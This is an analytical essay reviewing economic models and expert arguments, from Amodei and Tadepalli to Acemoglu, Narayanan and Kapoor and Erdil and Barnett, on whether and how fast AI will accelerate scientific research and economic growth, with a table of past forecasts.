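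In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that AI would have to do only 13% of the tasks that people now do in every sector, including research, for growth to become explosive. At 8%, long-run growth would double. The gap between these thresholds is small for the same reason that F ÷ (1 − F) rises steeply as F approaches 1. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much toward these thresholds as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has suffered less from diminishing returns.

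In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. This result and the 13% threshold both assume an elasticity of 1, so no task can become a bottleneck. That assumption is hard to defend because it implies that infinite software would make the economy infinitely large instead of 2% larger, and because the falling share of income that goes to computers suggests a much lower elasticity.

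Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter. As more AI workers are added to tasks AI can already do, each addition contributes less, and growth slows. They find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset this. Jones and Tonetti's fast projection shows the same result, with a strong bottleneck and rapid automation. Both teams therefore allow for an explosion, and its date depends mostly on how quickly automation reaches the tasks people still do. Davidson and colleagues add that an economy just past the threshold might need many decades to take off.

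In a review of these models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automated production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

### Two conditions for AI research

The feedback loop could be much more direct in AI research, where AI systems can do the research themselves. In 1966 the mathematician Irving J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, works out when better software alone could cause one, without more chips or human researchers. Two things would have to improve quickly enough.

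The first is efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI could do more tasks but became no more efficient, companies would only spread the same computing power over more work. Efficiency must therefore grow faster than the research effort that produces it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort has thus made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling required. The ratio of the growth rates is 1.07, and it needs to be above 1.

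The other condition concerns capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI grew more efficient but took over no new tasks, the people doing the rest would eventually limit the pace of research. Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and slightly less than half of that growth came from better software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, and again anything above 1 is enough.

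Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against treating that figure as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a firmer result. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would do the most to settle the question.

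The capability figure is probably too optimistic. It comes from 96 test tasks and assumes that AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents did all the engineering but chose poorly which ideas to pursue, a weakness that task length does not measure. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments are a strong bottleneck, as one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates suggests, meeting both conditions would not be enough.

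More chips could make up for some of this. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The more likely loops are also slower, since companies have to build factories before they can make more chips.

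A company can speed up for a while without meeting either condition. Progress quickens as AI takes over its first research tasks, but the acceleration fades if efficiency then grows too slowly, as in the table of bursts. A doubling like Anthropic's therefore cannot show whether the process will sustain itself. A better sign would be further acceleration while the company added neither staff nor computing power.

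### Forecasts for the next ten years

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy differ widely, even over a single decade. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points.

Acemoglu's method multiplies two quantities:

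total productivity gain = share of the economy's work that AI can do profitably × average cost saving on that work

Modest differences in the share of work where AI pays for itself, and in how much it cuts costs there, can produce a very large difference in the estimated gain. If AI pays for itself in 5% of work and cuts costs there by 15%, the gain is 0.75% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If it pays for itself in 20% of work and cuts costs there by 35%, the gain is 7%, or 0.7 points a year. These shares and savings are invented, but they show how two economists could use the same formula and reach such different estimates.

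Bazzichi and colleagues explain why Acemoglu's own figure is low. He expects companies to find only a limited share of tasks profitable to automate within ten years. He also argues that most studies of cost savings looked at tasks that are easy for AI, so savings on complicated work that depends on context should be smaller. The 2025 version of his paper still finds only modest gains.

The share of work is the input most likely to be out of date. In 2024, AI mostly helped with short tasks, but agents now complete some tasks that would take a person several hours. This suggests a higher figure than Acemoglu's, although companies still have to reorganise their work before they save money. His method also counts only savings on work people already do, so it would leave out the benefit of a cheaper battery that AI helped discover. A low or high result is therefore little evidence of whether research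 will feed on itself.

National productivity statistics may be starting to show an effect from AI. Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first wrote that the gains measured in individual studies had not yet reached the national figures. After a large upward revision to those figures, he changed his mind in March and now sees early signs of AI in them. Productivity growth also varies from year to year for other reasons, so it will take several more years of data to tell a gain of 0.1 percentage points from one of 0.7.

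## The case against a large speedup soon

Critics have given several reasons to expect little acceleration from AI, though national statistics may take years to show how much it has raised productivity. They differ over whether the speedup will be small, late or confined to a few fields. Most are responding to forecasts from AI companies, especially one by Dario Amodei.

### What the optimists expect

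Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and he thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them ten times as often. A few people make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25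 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

Even if Amodei is right about these discoveries, the overall speedup also depends on the rest of biology. Suppose they account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves add up, a tenfold rise in discoveries multiplies progress by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5. If every advance needs both kinds of work in sequence, with equal time originally spent on each, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8. Amodei reaches a tenfold overall speedup because he thinks nearly everything else in biology follows from the major discoveries.

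He also lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, such as using laboratory tests in place of animal experiments. But he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

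The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is optimistic because AI frees the supply of researchers from the limits of human training. This is mainly an argument about throughput. As Smith points out, more agents can study more questions at once even if they don't answer any single question sooner.

Smith also expects AI to make the wait between an experiment and the theory that explains it at least ten times shorter. Judging by his own examples, this would often save little time. Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data. A tenfold speedup would have saved them most of that year, but they would not have had the data any sooner. Smith accepts that research may still need people for long-term conceptual thinking, though he thinks this probably won't last much longer.

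### More papers without more breakthroughs

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that AI could even slow science down. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. They expect AI to widen this gap.

In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades as about as important as earlier ones, although science had far more people and money by then. Of the discoveries that won prizes in 1970, 90% had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% by 2015.

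That fall could mean that major discoveries have become rarer, but it could also mean that they have become more common, because the number of prizes is fixed and more deserving discoveries would lengthen the queue. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge problems with other measures too. AlphaFold, for example, scores as not disruptive on a common index of how "disruptive" papers are. The two think progress has clearly fallen relative to the resources spent on it, but are less sure that total progress has fallen.

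Their explanation is that scientists have limited attention. Suppose a researcher reads 200 of the 2,000 papers published in a field each year. A new paper then has a 10% chance of being read by that researcher. If AI triples the number of papers, the chance falls to about 3%. Readers then rely more on work that is already famous and are less likely to notice original papers. Universities make this worse by rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish, which discourages them from spending years on one risky idea. Narayanan and Kapoor compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

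AI could relieve this bottleneck if it did the reading as well. An agent could read all 6,000 papers and pick out the few that matter to a project. Whether this helped original work would depend on how the agent chose papers. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that search tools such as Google Scholar seem to direct even more attention to well-known papers.

Their other main concern is errors. They collected evidence of flawed machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to the offices of two US senators, describes a typical mistake, in which researchers train a model on the same data they later use to test it, so the model looks more accurate than it is. They advised the government to pay for better checking instead of encouraging scientists to adopt AI faster. However, these errors mostly involved older kinds of machine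 learning, and AI agents may help scientists find such mistakes, though the agents may also make new ones.

They also worry that scientists could keep a bad theory because it predicts well. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to their orbits. Similarly, an AI model trained on 10 million orbits predicted new ones very well without learning the law of gravity. General-purpose agents can also write out proofs and explanations, so this concern applies to them less directly. But people may be unable to follow the explanations, as with the 1,147-page physics proof that five physicists approved without fully understanding.

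A reader objected that the essay describes the AI of July 2025, while Amodei was writing about far more capable AI. This limits the essay's value as a forecast, although crowded journals and poor incentives would remain problems even with better AI.

The production-progress argument against a large speedup is that AI could quickly raise the number of papers while adding little to progress. This argument is strongest for academic science. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies lose customers when their software fails, so they have good reasons to fix it, whereas errors in published research can last for years.

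Forecasters can also mistake output for progress. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind describing AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". That figure counts the time it would once have taken to find each predicted protein structure in a laboratory. Nobody would have spent that time on most of them, so the figure greatly overstates the gain to biology.

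### Fields with slow feedback

Some sceptics accept that AI has transformed certain fields but doubt that it will do the same for others. In The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear. A program runs or fails, a computer can check a proof, and forecasters can compare today's forecast with tomorrow's weather. Cancer researchers, however, may wait years to see how a living body responds. Better thinking can help them choose experiments, but they still have to wait for the results.

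The results of 2026 fit this pattern. AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research had no score to guide them and wrote papers that reviewers rejected. In March, Anthropic wrote that the early stages of Amodei's compression were becoming visible. Its examples, all of them work done on computers, were new mathematical proofs, computational analyses that had once needed a team, and patterns found in data from millions of cells.

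Biology also lacks much of the data that AI would need. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, notes for example that when biologists move a plant gene into a bacterium, they often cannot predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell" that would answer such questions by computer, but they first need many more experiments on real cells.

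Mukunda concludes that AI's power is unlikely to keep climbing, because people use it first where it works best and the remaining problems suit it less. This assumes that fields with slow testing will stay slow, but his own account of the Wright brothers suggests otherwise. They tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which was far quicker than building and flying 200 aircraft. AI could likewise help researchers design faster tests.

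Amodei makes a related point about clinical trials. He argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs work only slightly better than the alternative, so researchers need a great many patients to detect the difference. In a simple comparison of two treatments,

patients needed ∝ 1 ÷ (size of the effect)²

A drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients in a trial. Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. But COVID-19 was also spreading fast, so researchers soon saw whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. A very effective drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would need fewer patients than a weak one, but researchers would still have to wait to see who developed the disease.

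Some drug company executives remain doubtful. Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that Eli Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, called "randomized human proof" the "long pole in the tent", meaning the step that limits the overall pace. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said that his company had tested about 50 AI companies on roughly 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Producing a drug alone is a demanding standard, and some of those companies may have used much weaker AI than today's.

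The feedback argument mainly concerns how far the speedup will spread. It allows for very fast progress in mathematics and software, but implies that slower fields won't speed up until someone finds quicker ways to test ideas in them.

### Ideas that wait for users

A useful invention has little effect until people adopt it, a problem the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, examines in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. EIG doubts that many more ideas from AI would be enough to produce a boom. It bases this doubt on a finding by Fort and colleagues that firms get no fewer ideas for their research money than before.

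EIG suggests several other possible causes of slow growth, which Fort and colleagues' study doesn't test. Ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest, and slower workforce growth has reduced the number of start-ups. Established firms may also use political connections to hold back competitors.

The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives everyday examples of slow adoption. London still employs Underground drivers at close to twice the national median wage, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare, where regulations and physical work cause many delays, make up more than a third of the US economy.

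AI could lengthen some of these delays. The Gradient describes how an opponent of a building project could use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which planners would have to answer. If AI helped developers prepare applications twice as fast but tripled the number of objections, approval could take longer.

Companies have had trouble turning AI into profits. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 MIT study in which only about 5% of AI pilot projects produced measurable value. In SiliconANGLE's *Measuring what matters* (2025), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson explains such results with a "J-curve", in which companies invest heavily in a new technology well before it produces measurable gains. We therefore can't tell from poor early results whether a technology will eventually produce gains. The study also provides little evidence about AI's effect on research, because it measured the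 pilots' success by their financial results.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about companies in an earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect companies to introduce AI slowly for important tasks, however fast it develops, because careless launches have failed badly and damaged reputations. In science, by contrast, they think researchers have adopted AI faster than journals and universities can check the results.

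Adoption may be quicker in medicine than in other fields. Amodei argues that new drugs, unlike nuclear power or supersonic aircraft, generally come into use once regulators approve them. A reader of EIG's essay added that AI systems can share what they have learned by copying it, while people have to be taught. Copying would help a small firm catch up with a leading one, but the small firm would still need permits, equipment and customers.

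Slow adoption mostly delays the speedup. It would also make the speedup smaller if some barriers to adoption were permanent, as they might be where a few firms dominate a market.

### The value of automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to transform the economy but doubt that research will be the main reason. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they calculate how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to growth. US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and a similar amount to public research, or roughly a fifth in total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management and learning on the job.

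This calculation probably understates the role of research, because companies buy more equipment partly to use new technology. In a standard growth model where labour has a weight of 0.6, the figure Erdil and Barnett use, a 1% rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67%. Research would then account for 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67 percentage points a year, or about 35% of the growth. That is considerably more than a fifth, but most of the growth would still come from other causes.

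They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. From a US government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judge that only six, including just one of the five most important, can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They therefore predict that AI will automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research.

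Events have only partly fitted that prediction so far. AI has solved famous mathematical problems, and Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, without AI first replacing most shop workers or estate agents. But AI has not taken over all the research in any science, so the prediction could still come true. It looks strongest for laboratory sciences and weakest for fields where all the work happens on a computer.

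Erdil and Barnett's argument is compatible with much faster research. AI could double the pace of many projects and still create more value in offices and factories than in research. They dispute how much of AI's economic effect will come through research, and whether research will change before other kinds of work.

Automating ordinary work could also speed up research projects. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to help science largely by doing the non-research work it depends on, such as building infrastructure for experiments. Faster construction would also shorten the stages of a power plant project that faster research and design would not shorten.

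### The record of past forecasts

Optimists have underestimated how long AI would take to change the way people work, though sceptics have often underestimated what it would be able to do. One disputed example is Amodei's 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi reports Amodei's reply that this had happened at Anthropic, though not everywhere, but still counts the forecast as wrong.

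| Made by | Forecast or claim | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Ten times more computing power would cost too much to be practical | Four technology companies alone expect about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026 | The Gradient; The Korea Times |
| Sceptics | High-quality text for training could run out by 2026 | The best models kept improving | The Gradient |
| Optimists | Medical schools should stop training radiologists | Job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021 | The Gradient |
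| Optimists | 27 predictions about self-driving cars that had come due by 2023 | All were wrong | The Gradient |
| Optimists | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | True at Anthropic by February 2026, but not overall | Zvi |

The Gradient also suggested that language models might be better seen as tools that imitate and pass on human culture than as general intelligences. That description hardly fits systems that have since proved theorems no person could prove. The essay's argument about bottlenecks has held up better, because it depends less on what AI can do than on the work AI leaves to others.

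Critics of AI forecasts compiled the self-driving list, so it may not represent optimists fairly. Missed dates also don't mean that the technology is impossible, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Self-driving cars took longer than expected partly because their training data didn't cover rare situations and mistakes on the road can kill people. AI for laboratories and factories may face the same difficulty.

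Amodei has a better record on AI itself. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he says models have improved about as he expected, give or take a year or two. According to Zvi, Amodei gave a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses" would exist within ten years and thought it might arrive in 2026. Today's agents meet parts of his definition, since they prove unsolved theorems and work for days on some tasks, but they fall short of it in open-ended research, where they make weak choices.

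The deadline for his biology forecast has not passed, though he has described its timing in different ways. At an Anthropic event on 30 June 2026, he said he did not expect the compression within two years and that it might come in a decade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«كلود للبحث العلمي» نموذج مطور لتسريع الأبحاث الطبية واكتشاف الأدوية*. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July he said AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around research.

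By November he sounded much more confident. Kalinic reports that in a video for investors before Anthropic's public share sale, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in less than a decade". Human trials and regulatory review have taken about ten and a half years on average. To meet that date, most of the necessary drugs would already have to be in trials, or trials would have to become much shorter.

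Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that in August Amodei expected early signs of progress in biology within months, but almost any promising laboratory result could count as one. A more demanding test would be whether AI-discovered drugs start to clearly exceed the historical 40% success rate in phase II trials.
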